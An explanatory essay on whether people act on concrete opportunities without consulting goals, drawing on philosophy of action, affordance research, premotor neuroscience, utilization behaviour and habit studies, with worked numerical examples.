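# How people act on concrete opportunities without consulting explicit goals

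## The goal-directed picture of action and the claim against it

Goal-directed action is behaviour that a person, animal or machine produces to bring about some outcome. The usual account in philosophy, psychology, economics and artificial intelligence is that people have goals, work out how to reach them, and act on the result. Some people in all these fields have defended a rival account, in which human goals are short-lived, vague and inconsistent, and people mostly act on the concrete opportunities in front of them without checking them against any goal. Here, a goal is a represented outcome that a person or machine could compare options against. An opportunity is an action that the present situation makes possible and that the person can perceive.

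Suppose a woman walks into her kitchen and, twenty minutes later, sits down to a spinach omelette. One explanation starts with her goal, which was to have breakfast before work. She knew she had eggs and spinach, decided on an omelette, and broke the job into steps: wash the spinach, beat the eggs, heat the pan. She put the steps in order and carried them out, and when some egg ran down the side of the stove, she added a step to deal with it.

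Or she came in, saw the kettle and filled it. When she opened the fridge for milk, she noticed a bag of spinach on its last day and took it out, along with the eggs next to it. Last night's pan was still on the stove, so she cooked them in that. Some egg ran down the side, and she wiped it up with the cloth she was holding. When the food looked done, she ate it. She never compared what she was doing with an idea of how the morning should turn out.

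Both stories describe the same twenty minutes of visible behaviour, but they differ over what selected each movement. David Chapman, a former AI researcher who has stated the rival claim in much the same terms as above, prefers the second. On the website Meaningness, Chapman writes that breakfast ingredients are floppy, sticky and runny, and that nobody could spell out in advance every finger motion needed to make an omelette. He also writes that making breakfast has a purpose, which is to have a breakfast to eat, so the two sides agree that the cook's behaviour is purposeful.

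In *The ethnomethodological flip*, also on Meaningness, Chapman recommends starting from breakfast rather than chess, because formal games make up a tiny part of what people do and their designers have removed the vagueness. That seems fair, but breakfast favors the critics about as much as chess favors the planners, because the stakes are low, everything is in one room, and she has done it many times. Applying for a mortgage would be much harder to describe in the critics' terms.

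### Three forms of the standard picture

In philosophy, the standard picture owes most to Donald Davidson. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection that opens with a famous 1963 paper, Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, an urge or a sense of duty, and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the primary reason and argued that it causes the action. His argument relies on cases where someone has more than one reason to act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus has some, but not go for that reason. Either desire would make sense of the trip. On Davidson's account, the haircut was Larry's reason because wanting it made him go. Many philosophers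 of the time thought that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later survey, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

Later philosophers added to desire and belief an intention, which is a decision to do something now or later. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone who wants clean teeth and believes this requires a dentist will not go to one until they intend to. In what David Velleman named the standard story of action, desire and belief jointly cause an intention, which causes the body to move.

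The goal-directed picture commits philosophers to less than its critics tend to assume. Davidson's pro attitudes range from lifelong traits to "the most passing fancy", such as a sudden desire to touch someone's elbow. We can always write out a short argument from the attitude and the belief to the action, but for Davidson that argument is part of analyzing what it is to act for a reason, and the agent need not go through it. His account therefore still covers a cook who acts on a thirty-second whim without deliberating.

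Early AI researchers turned the picture into a far more demanding procedure. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists its parts: a set of states, including a start and a goal; operators that change one state into another; a procedure for finding the differences between two states; and a table that links each difference to operators that may reduce it. The program compares the current state with the goal state, picks an operator relevant to the difference, and applies it. If it can't apply the operator yet, it sets a subgoal of making the operator applicable. For example, if the eggs are raw and the goal is cooked eggs, frying removes the difference but requires a hot pan, so the next step is to heat the pan.

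Such a search produces a plan, a description of steps towards a goal, in the head or on paper. In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram applied the idea to people. For them, a plan was "essentially the same as a program for a computer", a phrase that Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, identifies as the origin of the view he wants to replace. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, criticizes the same view, which she describes as the view that plans come before action and prescribe it at whatever level of detail one likes. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still thought that Newell and Simon's analysis of means and ends could serve as a general characterization of human cognition. Of the three forms, this one conflicts most directly with the second breakfast story, because the program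 needs the goal state every time it looks for a difference.

Economists start from choices. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions of consistency (one is that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then there is a utility function for that person, a single numerical ranking of outcomes, and the person acts as if choosing whichever action has the highest expected utility:

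EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(o(a, s))

Here *a* is an action and *s* is a possible state of the world. The chooser gives state *s* the probability p(s), o(a, s) is the outcome of doing *a* in that state, and u gives the utility of that outcome. Σₛ sums the products over all states. Suppose the eggs are fresh with probability 0.9. A good omelette has utility 10, a bad one −20, and toast 6 whatever the state of the eggs. The omelette's expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, which is higher than the toast's. If the probability of fresh eggs falls to 0.8, the omelette's expected utility falls to 4, and toast is the better choice.

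The words "as if" matter because the theorems behind the formula concern only what consistent choices look like from outside, not whether anyone does the multiplication. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved such theorems in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage did so in 1954 for probabilities that are a matter of personal judgement. The woman could fit the formula perfectly without having any numbers in her head or representing any outcome. Inconsistent choices therefore threaten this form of the picture, but discoveries about what goes on in people's heads do not.

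### The rival claim in four parts

The opposition came from several traditions. In phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, Martin Heidegger published a description of everyday activity in 1927, which Hubert Dreyfus later used to argue against AI. Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies how people reason and get things done in ordinary settings. Anthropologists such as Suchman and Jean Lave observed how people think in offices and supermarkets. The ecological psychologist James Gibson coined the word affordance for what an object or place lets a particular creature do, as a chair lets a person sit. Psychologists of habit study learned links between cues and actions. A cue is a feature of the situation that brings an action or a goal to mind, and through a learned link it starts an action without the person weighing the outcome. At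 MIT in the 1980s, Philip Agre, Chapman and Rodney Brooks built programs and robots based on similar ideas. The Daoist ideal of *wuwei*, or "nonaction", is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, on one reading, as a way of acting that is neither unconscious nor goal-oriented.

These people do not all assert the same thing. Agre complained that a determined theorist can view absolutely anything in human life as an instance of planning, and the complaint applies just as well to a critic who is determined to see a response to the situation everywhere. To be testable, the rival claim has to come apart into separate theses:

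- Human goals are transient: they come and go.
- Human goals are nebulous: they lack exact content.
- Human goals are inconsistent: they conflict with one another.
- People select most of their actions without consulting a goal, that is, without retrieving it and using it to select the present action.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Someone who forms a clear new goal every minute, acts on it and then drops it has transient goals but consults them constantly. A soldier with one exact, lifelong ambition might spend most days following drill without consulting that ambition.

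The easiest part of the claim to accept is that goals are transient. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025), a machine learning paper that does not address this debate, lists as a property of human life that goals depend on context and change over time. It is still unclear what happens to a goal when a person stops thinking about it. Evidence that interrupted people lose their goals, or resume them only when something in view reminds them, would support the claim. Evidence that goals return unprompted, or that knowing what someone wanted in January predicts what they do in June, in a new house and a new job, would count against it.

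Nebulous goals are vague, which is different from being general. Davidson observed that someone who wants to turn on the light does not want one particular flick of the switch; any of an indefinitely large number of actions would do. That want is general but precise, since the light is either on or off. By contrast, according to Chapman, there is no absolute truth about whether a cook has made an omelette, and the family may have to negotiate over it. People who cannot say beforehand what would satisfy them, and who judge the same result differently on different days, would be evidence for nebulous goals. A person who reliably rejects near misses, including kinds they have never met before, has a goal with definite content, even if they cannot put it into words.

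Conflict between goals can be mild, or it can be damaging to the goal-directed picture. *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity*, a 1986 paper by Chapman and Agre that Chapman has republished on Meaningness, describes a mild case. Chapman comes home pushing a bicycle loaded with groceries. At the door he thinks of a dozen actions, which serve many different goals, and about twenty considerations about their order. He has reason to pocket his keys at once, to free a hand for the bicycle, but also to keep them out until he has locked the door, which he cannot do until the bicycle is inside. He pockets them and takes them out again later. An economist can accept this kind of conflict, because a utility function can represent trade-offs between aims. The damaging kind would produce choices that no utility function fits. A person who in unchanged circumstances takes porridge over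 toast, toast over eggs and eggs over porridge would need u(porridge) > u(toast) > u(eggs) > u(porridge), which no numbers can satisfy. If choices that look erratic turned out to fit one stable order, once researchers allowed for slips and changes of appetite, that would be evidence against the thesis.

The dispute is mostly about whether people consult goals when they select actions, and introspection is poor evidence for this. Chapman and Agre themselves hold that people are good at rationalising their actions afterwards, with explanations that have no causal connection to what they did. If so, the twenty considerations at the front door are suspect too. Psychologists have a better test in the laboratory, where an action counts as goal-directed if it changes when the value of its outcome changes, or when its link to that outcome changes. Suppose the woman has gone off her usual coffee.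 If she keeps reaching for the tin, a cue probably starts the movement without her consulting a goal. If she stops the first time, before she has tasted the coffee again and been disappointed, then something about the outcome influenced her choice.

Even with a good test, the claim that people take most actions without consulting an explicit goal depends on what counts as an action. The claim is nearly trivial if every grip on the spatula counts, but bold if only choices such as whether to cook or to buy something on the way do. The critics have plenty of evidence about plans, but it does not establish the claim, because a person can consult a goal without having a plan. Chapman and Agre argue that people plan very little in daily life and never more than a dozen steps at a time. Yet a cook who never looks two steps ahead may still consult a goal constantly by asking herself what would get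 food on the table soonest. As Agre writes, "Rational, goal-directed activity need not be organized by a plan."

### Four senses of having a goal

Some of the disagreement is about what it means to "have" a goal. The woman is consulting a goal when she thinks of the 7:50 train and decides to skip the toast. She also has a goal that is stored but not in use, since she still intends to repay her sister even though she never thinks about it during breakfast.

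Evolution or training can also give a creature an aim that it does not represent. A liking for fat helped our ancestors store energy, and a person can butter her toast thickly without thinking about energy. The counterpart in machine learning is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action and may or may not represent a goal. Lange and Kording cite model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward which actions to take, as proof that adaptive behaviour can emerge in a reactive system with no explicit internal model.

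Lastly, an observer can attribute a goal to her in order to predict what she will do. Economists use utility functions this way, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett bases a general account of goals and beliefs on the same idea. Davidson's primary reason does not fit neatly into any of the four senses, since a desire can cause an action without the agent recalling it and comparing options against it.

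Both sides could claim an example from Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001). Someone sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. There are good reasons to run, since the runner might reach the bus in time or the driver might notice and wait, but quite possibly the runner has neither reason in mind and feels only dismay. Butterfill concludes that some purposive actions happen because they are in fact reasonable, and others because the agent takes them to be reasonable. The runner still cares about catching the bus, though, so a person can have a goal while being unaware of their reasons for acting. Critics therefore need more than examples of unreflective action to show that people act without goals.

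A critic and a defender of the goal-directed picture can disagree about whether the woman in the kitchen had the goal of eating breakfast and both be right, because they mean different things by having a goal. The critic says she didn't have it because her mind was on the radio the whole time, meaning that she was not consulting the goal. The defender says she did because, if anyone had asked her at ten past seven what she was doing, she would have said "making breakfast". By this the defender means that she had the goal stored, or that it is fair to attribute it to her.

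Suppose a message arrives to say that the office is providing breakfast, and she puts the eggs back. This could equally mean that the goal was directing her all along, as a defender may conclude, or that the message reminded her of a goal that had been inactive since she filled the kettle. An economist who fits a utility function to a year of her breakfasts and predicts the next one has shown that her choices are orderly, but a well-trained policy would produce the same order. Critics are also wrong to infer from her absent-mindedness at the stove that she had no goal. It shows at most that she was not consulting one, since a glance at the clock at 7:40 may still remind her of the train and send her out of the door with the omelette half eaten.

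## How the sight of an object prepares an action

In the second breakfast story, the woman saw the kettle and filled it. Seeing the kettle can explain why she filled it only if the sight partly prepared her to pick it up, as well as showing her that it was on the counter.

Gibson used the term "affordance" for what an environment makes it possible for an animal to do. In one of his examples, a surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. Thin ice therefore affords support to a duck but not to a person. Gibson held that animals perceive affordances directly, without first building an internal model of the scene and working out what they could do in it.

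Gibson's followers have argued over whether an affordance belongs to the object (a chair affords sitting even in an empty room) or to the relation between object and user (a chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby). Mistakes about affordances are a harder problem for direct perception. Designers describe false affordances, such as a pull handle on a door that must be pushed, and hidden ones, such as a cupboard that opens when you press its blank front.

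In *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, Liao and Holz (2025) use such mistakes to argue that people infer affordances. Computational rationality is the idea that people choose as well as they can with limited information, time and mental effort. On this account, people have access only to an internal model built from limited sensory input, which they use to estimate how likely an action is to succeed (confidence) and how good the result would be (predicted utility). They may recognize features that went with the action before, such as a mug's handle, or imagine the movement, as when someone wonders whether they will fit through a narrow door. People rarely tap someone on the head because, although they are confident they could do it, they predict little utility from it. Liao and Holz defend the theory with thought experiments rather than data, but it explains errors, which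 Gibson's account struggles to do.

It also implies that goals influence perception, because predicted utility depends on what the person wants. This seems to support the goal-directed picture, though maybe only a little. Liao and Holz think that people learn these estimates by trial and error and rely more on recognition as they gain experience. After a few hundred mornings, the woman might recognize the kettle as worth filling without thinking of coffee.

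Seeing an object seems to prepare actions that the person has no instruction to perform. Rounis and Humphreys (2015), in *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"*, describe an experiment by Tucker and Ellis in which people pressed a button with the left or right hand to report an object's orientation. The object's handle was irrelevant to the task, but people responded slightly faster when it suited the hand they had to use. This result doesn't show that seeing an object is enough to make someone pick it up.

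People's goals also change the effect. Rounis and Humphreys report that a woman with a degenerative brain disease was asked to pick up a cup with the hand on the same side as the cup. If the cup was on her left and its handle pointed right, she tended to grab it with her right hand. She did this less when the cup was upside down, although the handle was in the same place, and she did not have this problem in a task that only required pointing. Borghi and Riggio (2015), in *Stable and variable affordances are both automatic and flexible*, conclude from both kinds of evidence that an object automatically evokes several actions, and that people's goals then help to select among them.

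### A contest between possible movements

In 2007, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed the affordance competition hypothesis to explain how such preparation might turn into a choice. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, contrast it with the textbook sequence of perceiving, deciding and then planning a movement. They accept that answering an email probably follows roughly that order. But in most of what animals do, they think, deciding what to do and working out how to do it happen at the same time and in the same circuits.

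Suppose the woman opens the fridge and could reach for either the milk or the spinach. Visual information travels from the back of her brain through the parietal cortex to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare and guide movements. Each cell in the relevant circuits is most active for reaches in one direction, so the two items produce two peaks of activity. Her brain has begun to prepare both reaches before settling on either. Cells for similar movements excite one another and cells for different movements inhibit one another, so as one peak grows, it suppresses the other.

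The prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, influence the competition between possible actions by adding signals that reflect likely rewards, drawbacks, rules and the identity of the objects. When the activity for one action is high enough, the reach begins, and the same cells guide the hand. The competition continues during the movement, so the person can still change their mind.

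Some invented numbers show how the result can change. Give each reach an input, which is the sum of the object's salience (how much it stands out), the reward that the reach has brought in the past and any boost from a current goal. The activity for each reach is its input minus half the activity for the other:

milk activity = milk input − 0.5 × spinach activity

spinach activity = spinach input − 0.5 × milk activity

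She reaches for an item if its activity settles above 7.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Milk input: salience + reward + goal | Spinach input: salience + reward + goal | Milk activity | Spinach activity | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinach at the back of the shelf | 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 | 8 | 4 | milk |
| Spinach at the front | 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 | 8 + 3 + 0 = 11 | 6 | 8 | spinach |
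| Spinach at the front, but she now wants white coffee | 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 | 8 + 3 + 0 = 11 | 10 | 6 | milk |

Inhibition exaggerates small differences. For example, inputs of 10 and 8 end up as activities of 8 and 4. In the first two situations, she acts without the influence of any goal. In the third, a goal reverses the outcome even though it supplies only 3 of the milk's 13 points. If the bag of spinach then started to slide off the shelf, its salience might rise enough for it to win again.

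The most distinctive part of the hypothesis is that the choice takes place among the possible movements themselves, rather than in a more abstract system that then directs movement. Cisek and Kalaska cite an experiment by Ghez and colleagues in which people had to choose quickly between two targets. When the targets were close together, people's hands set off between them and veered towards one on the way. When the targets were far apart, people picked one at random and went straight to it. If the choice had been made in a more abstract system, the distance between the targets should not have mattered.

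### One plan or two?

The best-known evidence that the brain prepares several actions at once comes from monkeys. Cisek and Kalaska recorded from cells in the dorsal premotor cortex, a region involved in reaching, while a monkey waited to learn which of two opposite targets was correct. Cues for both targets appeared and then vanished, so the monkey had to remember them. A colour cue then indicated the correct target, and a later signal allowed the monkey to move.

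During the wait, cells for both directions were active. They responded to the locations of the two cues within about 70 milliseconds, but activity that predicted the monkey's choice began after 110 to 130 milliseconds. Once the colour appeared, activity for the correct reach grew and activity for the other fell. Cisek and Kalaska concluded that the monkey had prepared both reaches before seeing the colour, rather than memorizing two places and planning a reach afterwards.

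Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, questioned this conclusion. Earlier researchers had used single electrodes and averaged over many trials to reduce noise, which assumes that the monkey does much the same thing on every trial. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that one cell fires 40 times a second when the monkey plans to reach left and 10 times a second when it plans to reach right, and that a second cell does the opposite. If the monkey plans left on half the trials and right on the other half, both cells average 25 times a second. These averages look like two half-strength plans, although the monkey never had more than one plan at a time.

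Cisek and Kalaska had a way to check whether a monkey was planning for both targets at once or for only one on each trial. If the monkey picked one target at random on each trial, cells tuned to the two targets should exceed a baseline level about half the time. A much higher rate would suggest two plans. Dekleva and colleagues found such a rate in their own averaged data, but they also found it in simulated data that contained only single plans, provided that the simulated monkey nearly always started with the same favourite target. The check can therefore rule out single plans chosen at random, but not single plans that strongly favour one target.

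To examine single trials, the researchers implanted arrays of 96 electrodes in two monkeys and recorded many cells at once. They used trials with one target to learn what activity corresponded to a plan for each direction. On these trials, they could identify the direction from activity during the waiting period 97% of the time in one monkey and 98% in the other. They then measured how closely activity on two-target trials resembled plans for both directions at once. Simulated double plans exceeded their cut-off on this measure 84% and 87% of the time. The real activity exceeded it only 6% and 3% of the time, close to the 3% and 1% for single-target trials. The monkey's first plan also tended to predict which target it chose on trials without a cue, and some of its mistakes on trials with a cue.

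This is strong evidence that the monkeys made one plan at a time in that task, and it leaves the older recordings hard to interpret. It does not settle what Cisek and Kalaska's monkey did, because in the later experiment the correct target lit up again, so the monkeys had less need to keep both targets in mind.

The result fits poorly with Cisek's account of affordance competition, but if anything it supports the broader idea that opportunities prompt actions. The monkeys prepared a reach before they knew whether it was the right one, and that early plan influenced what they did next.

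### Evidence from people

Experiments on human reaching are ambiguous in a similar way. Gallivan and Chapman (2014), in *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making*, showed people up to four circles on a touchscreen. Participants had to start reaching within 325 milliseconds. One circle turned black only after they started, and they had another 425 milliseconds to touch it. Their hands first moved towards the middle of the possible targets. In earlier experiments by the same group, more salient targets also drew the hand towards them.

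Gallivan and Chapman interpret the middle path as a blend of several reaches prepared together. Dekleva and colleagues point out that it could equally be a single sensible plan for an uncertain task. A tennis player, for example, follows a single plan in returning to the middle of the baseline, because the next shot could go to either side.

Brain scans provide some evidence that people plan several possible actions at once. Schach, Lindner and Braun (2022), in *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning*, scanned 19 people who saw one, two or four possible targets and then waited to learn which was the real one. They had to press a sequence of buttons to reach it. Activity in parietal and premotor areas during the wait increased with the number of targets and the length of the sequences. A model in which people planned the sequences in advance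 fitted this activity better than one in which they only remembered the targets.

When there were one or two targets, people responded faster than in a control condition without advance information. They did not when there were four, which suggests that the amount they can prepare is limited. Schach and colleagues acknowledge that such scans are too slow to distinguish several simultaneous plans from single plans made in rapid succession.

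If actions compete, a person might be able to switch from one to another without a separate step to stop the first. Zhong, Pouratian and Christopoulos tested this with a joystick task and a computer model in *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (2025). People were slower to start moving when they knew they might have to stop, but not when they might have to switch. This suggests they do not hold back in case they have to switch.

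People took longer to switch mid-movement to a target that had been visible from the start than to one that had just appeared. The delay remained when Zhong and colleagues tested six people without rewards, so disappointment at a smaller reward does not seem to explain it. They infer that competition alone is enough for switching to a known alternative, while an unexpected target may trigger a separate pause mechanism. This inference rests on reaction times and simulations, and nobody has yet confirmed it with brain recordings.

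### Patients who use whatever is in front of them

People see hundreds of usable objects a day and leave most of them alone. But in 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who would take a glass and use it if he put it within reach. He called this utilization behaviour. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, give the example of a patient who puts on a pair of spectacles lying in front of him, then picks up a second pair and puts it on over the first.

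Whole settings can have the same effect, which Lhermitte called environmental dependency syndrome. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reports that two patients who heard Lhermitte's home called a museum began to inspect the furniture and comment on the pictures. Another patient, a former teacher, started to teach the doctors when he was in a lecture room with a board and pens.

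People with utilization behaviour do not feel that anything has gone wrong. When asked about an action, a patient will say that "he wanted to do that". People with anarchic hand syndrome also have a hand that grasps and uses things, but they complain that it moves against their will and sometimes hold it down with the other hand. Moore and Fletcher suggest that people with an anarchic hand can still compare its movements with their goals, whereas people with utilization behaviour have lost access to their goals and explain their actions afterwards. Healthy people sometimes invent reasons for their actions too, so these explanations alone are not a sign of brain damage.

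However, lost access to goals cannot fully explain utilization behaviour. Rounis and Humphreys describe an experiment in which patients with this behaviour heard an odd instruction, such as to put the saucer on the cup. They could repeat the instruction correctly but still put the cup on the saucer. These patients had access to the goal, at least in words, but it did not determine what they did.

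Lhermitte proposed that the frontal lobes normally inhibit actions that the parietal lobes would otherwise produce in response to objects. On this view, healthy people also begin to prepare a grasp when they see a cup, but usually suppress it. In *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014) warn that "inhibition" often just renames what it is supposed to explain.

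In their own model, evidence builds up for each possible action until one of them reaches a threshold, and the rules of the current task influence this process. Someone faced with crisps and a carrot leaves the crisps alone because "eat the carrot" reaches the threshold first. Frontal damage might then weaken the influence of instructions on this process, rather than damage a mechanism that stops actions. This would fit the cup and saucer case rather well.

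Evidence from these patients calls for caution. Estimates of how common the behaviour is vary widely. Iaccarino and colleagues cite one study that found it in about 80% of patients with frontotemporal dementia and another that never observed it in that disease. The location of the brain damage also varies across reported cases, from several parts of the frontal lobes to the thalamus and the caudate nucleus, deep inside the brain.

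Whether patients use an object also depends on how they are tested. Besnard and colleagues tested 30 patients with frontal damage. None used objects that were lying nearby, 3 used objects that the examiner handed to them, and 12 used objects that suddenly appeared while the patients were describing everyday activities. A patient who receives a glass from a doctor may reasonably think that the doctor wants them to use it, so Besnard and colleagues suspect that some of these patients misread the examiner's intentions.

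Even if everyone agreed on the facts, they would not show that healthy people constantly suppress the same behaviour. A broken ankle makes people limp, but that does not mean that healthy ankles suppress limping. The handle experiments are better evidence about healthy people, although their effects are much less dramatic.

### Goals as one bias among several

Affordance competition shows how a person could act without consulting a goal, as the woman does in the first two rows of the invented example. It does not rule out a role for goals, since the hypothesis includes signals about rules and values from the prefrontal cortex, and healthy people hardly ever put on a second pair of spectacles. A critic can fairly cite it for the weaker claim that a goal is one of several influences on action, and that the others sometimes outweigh it.

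The hypothesis also leaves open whether a particular bias comes from a goal. The extra 3 points for the milk might come from the woman's thought of white coffee or from a learned link between opening the fridge and taking out the milk, and either would have the same effect on the contest.

The contest also includes only actions she could take right now. *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity only when specific stimulus–response associations are known* (2019) gives the example of someone who chooses boots on a shop's website and goes to buy them later. In that study, premotor cortex activity reflected a monkey's decision only if the monkey knew which movement went with which answer, so some decisions must form elsewhere in the brain.

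*Should I stay or should I go?*, a review of research on goal-directed action, treats choosing a goal and choosing a movement as separate processes that probably happen, to some extent, one after the other. Before reaching for the milk can compete with reaching for the spinach, a woman has to open the fridge. She may open it because she wants breakfast or because the door is in front of her, and a two-target experiment cannot show which.

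## How a familiar cue starts a habitual action

The woman may open the fridge out of habit, because she has opened it at that point on several hundred other mornings. She may have first opened it to get breakfast, but the learned link between cue and action now works without that goal.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe how such links form. Someone repeats a rewarded action in a stable setting, and each repetition slightly strengthens an association in memory between the action and whatever usually accompanies it. The cue can be a place, a person who is usually there or, as Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, add, the action that normally comes just before. For the woman, switching on the kettle might be enough. The cue brings the next action to mind, and she tends to do it unless she has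 both a reason and the time to stop herself. (An if-then plan also ties an action to a cue, but through a decision instead of repetition.)

Habit can affect an action at two points. In habitual instigation, the cue selects the action. In habitual execution, the action runs smoothly once begun, however the person chose it. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, a journal editorial, gives the example of a regular tea drinker who has merged putting the bag in the pot, adding water and pouring into a single unit, "make tea". She might think hard about whether to have tea and then make it automatically, or pick up her phone without thinking and then write a careful message.

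Only instigation is relevant to whether people select actions without consulting a goal, and instigation habits seem to be weaker for complex behaviours than for simple ones. *Some habits are more work than others*, a study of how people keep up repeated behaviours, found this difference even when people had already established both kinds. This fits the earlier suspicion that the critics' view applies to eating breakfast but not to applying for a mortgage.

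### Stored values and fresh calculations

Reinforcement learning offers a simple explanation of why someone might go on doing a thing that is no longer worth doing. A model-free learner keeps a single number for each action in each situation, which summarizes how rewarding the action has been. This is a cached value, written Q. After each attempt, the learner adjusts it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves Q. Suppose the woman's Q for reaching for the coffee tin starts at 0, each cup gives a reward of 1, and α = 0.1. The first cup raises Q to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After n cups, Q is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so thirty cups bring it to about 0.96.

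Then a stomach bug leaves her disgusted by coffee. The next cup would give a reward of 0, but she has not drunk it yet, so Q is still 0.96 and she reaches for the tin. Q falls only as she drinks coffee and finds it unpleasant, to 0.86 after one cup and below 0.5 after seven.

A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out its value when the choice comes up:

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · u(o)

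P(o | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and u(o) is what that outcome is worth to her now. If the tin leads to coffee with probability 0.95 and to nothing of value otherwise, V is 0.95 when coffee is worth 1. If coffee becomes worth 0, V falls to 0 immediately, even before she touches the tin. The calculation uses a represented outcome to choose an action, so it amounts to consulting a goal. It also takes longer than looking up a number and requires her to know what her actions lead to.

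Wood and colleagues also describe a model by K. J. Miller and others in which the habit system favors whatever the person has done most often, regardless of how it turned out, rather than relying on cached values. Under this model, seven unpleasant cups of coffee would strengthen the habit, because each is another repetition.

### What people report about their days

Early estimates of how much of daily life is habitual came from diaries. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, asked people every hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They classed a behaviour as habitual if the person did it almost daily in a stable setting. People's thoughts tended to wander during habitual behaviour, whereas they tended to think about what they were doing when it was less routine. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, estimated that people repeat about 45% of their behaviour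 almost daily in the same place. That figure measures repetition, so it can include deliberate actions, such as a surgeon operating in the same theatre every morning.

In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for seven days. At each prompt, participants reported what they were doing, how far they had started it without conscious thought, how automatically they were doing it and how much they had wanted to do it. According to these reports, people started 65% of their behaviours out of habit and carried out 88% habitually, and 76% of the behaviours were in line with their intentions. Rebar, in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, infers that people automate around two-thirds of their daily decisions.

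A report like this can show that someone began an action without noticing any deliberation, but not what caused the action, because a goal may also influence people unnoticed. People also seem to misjudge their own habits. In a study that Wood and colleagues describe, coffee drinkers rated how much habit and tiredness led them to drink coffee, then recorded their tiredness, surroundings and coffee drinking eight times a day for a week. Habit and tiredness had effects of about the same size, but the drinkers had rated tiredness as much more influential. If Rebar's participants had the same bias, the 65% figure is too low.

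How broadly each activity is defined also matters. Working or studying was among the most common answers, but a person who sits down at her desk out of habit may then make many deliberate decisions as she works.

Intention and habit overlap heavily in these figures. Since 76% of behaviours were intended, at most 24% were both habitually instigated and unintended, and at least 41% were both habitually instigated and intended. This counts against the view that people mostly act regardless of what they want, but less strongly against the narrower claim that they don't consult a goal at the time. Wood and colleagues call a habit "goal aligned" if it serves a goal without depending on one. For example, wearing a seat belt keeps a driver safe, but the driver can reach for the belt without having safety in mind, even unconsciously.

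When a habit and a goal favor the same action, researchers can't tell from the action which one produced it. Experiments therefore need situations in which the two favor different actions.

### Spoiling the reward

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain how Adams and Dickinson did this with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then devalue the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Back at the lever, the rat gets no pellets at all. This precaution matters because a rat that tasted the pellets again could learn that pressing no longer pays, and even a cached value would fall. After moderate training, rats press less for food they have gone off. After extensive training, they keep pressing.

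In the contingency test, experimenters leave the reward as attractive as before and change its link to the action. They measure that link as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

A positive ΔP means acting makes the reward more likely. If experimenters make ΔP negative, the animal would do better to stop, so an animal that carries on is probably acting from habit.

Even rats do not always follow this pattern. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that rats in many studies still adjusted their behavior after long training. Those that kept pressing a little may have been checking whether the lever still worked, or may still have wanted the food somewhat.

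In the best-known test of an everyday human habit, *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or stale popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much of the stale as of the fresh, and neither hunger nor liking made much difference to how much they ate. People with weaker habits ate less of the stale popcorn. People with strong cinema habits also ate less of the stale popcorn when they watched music videos in a darkened meeting room instead. According to USC, Wood's university, habitual eaters at the cinema also ate less of it when they had to use their non-dominant hand.

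This result is impressive, but the study differs from the rat experiment because the film-goers tasted stale popcorn with every mouthful. A cached value with α = 0.1 would have more than halved within seven mouthfuls. Their persistence fits better with a link that depends on repetition alone, or with people not paying much attention to the taste. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to have strong habits, and regular popcorn eaters may want different things from an evening out than other people do.

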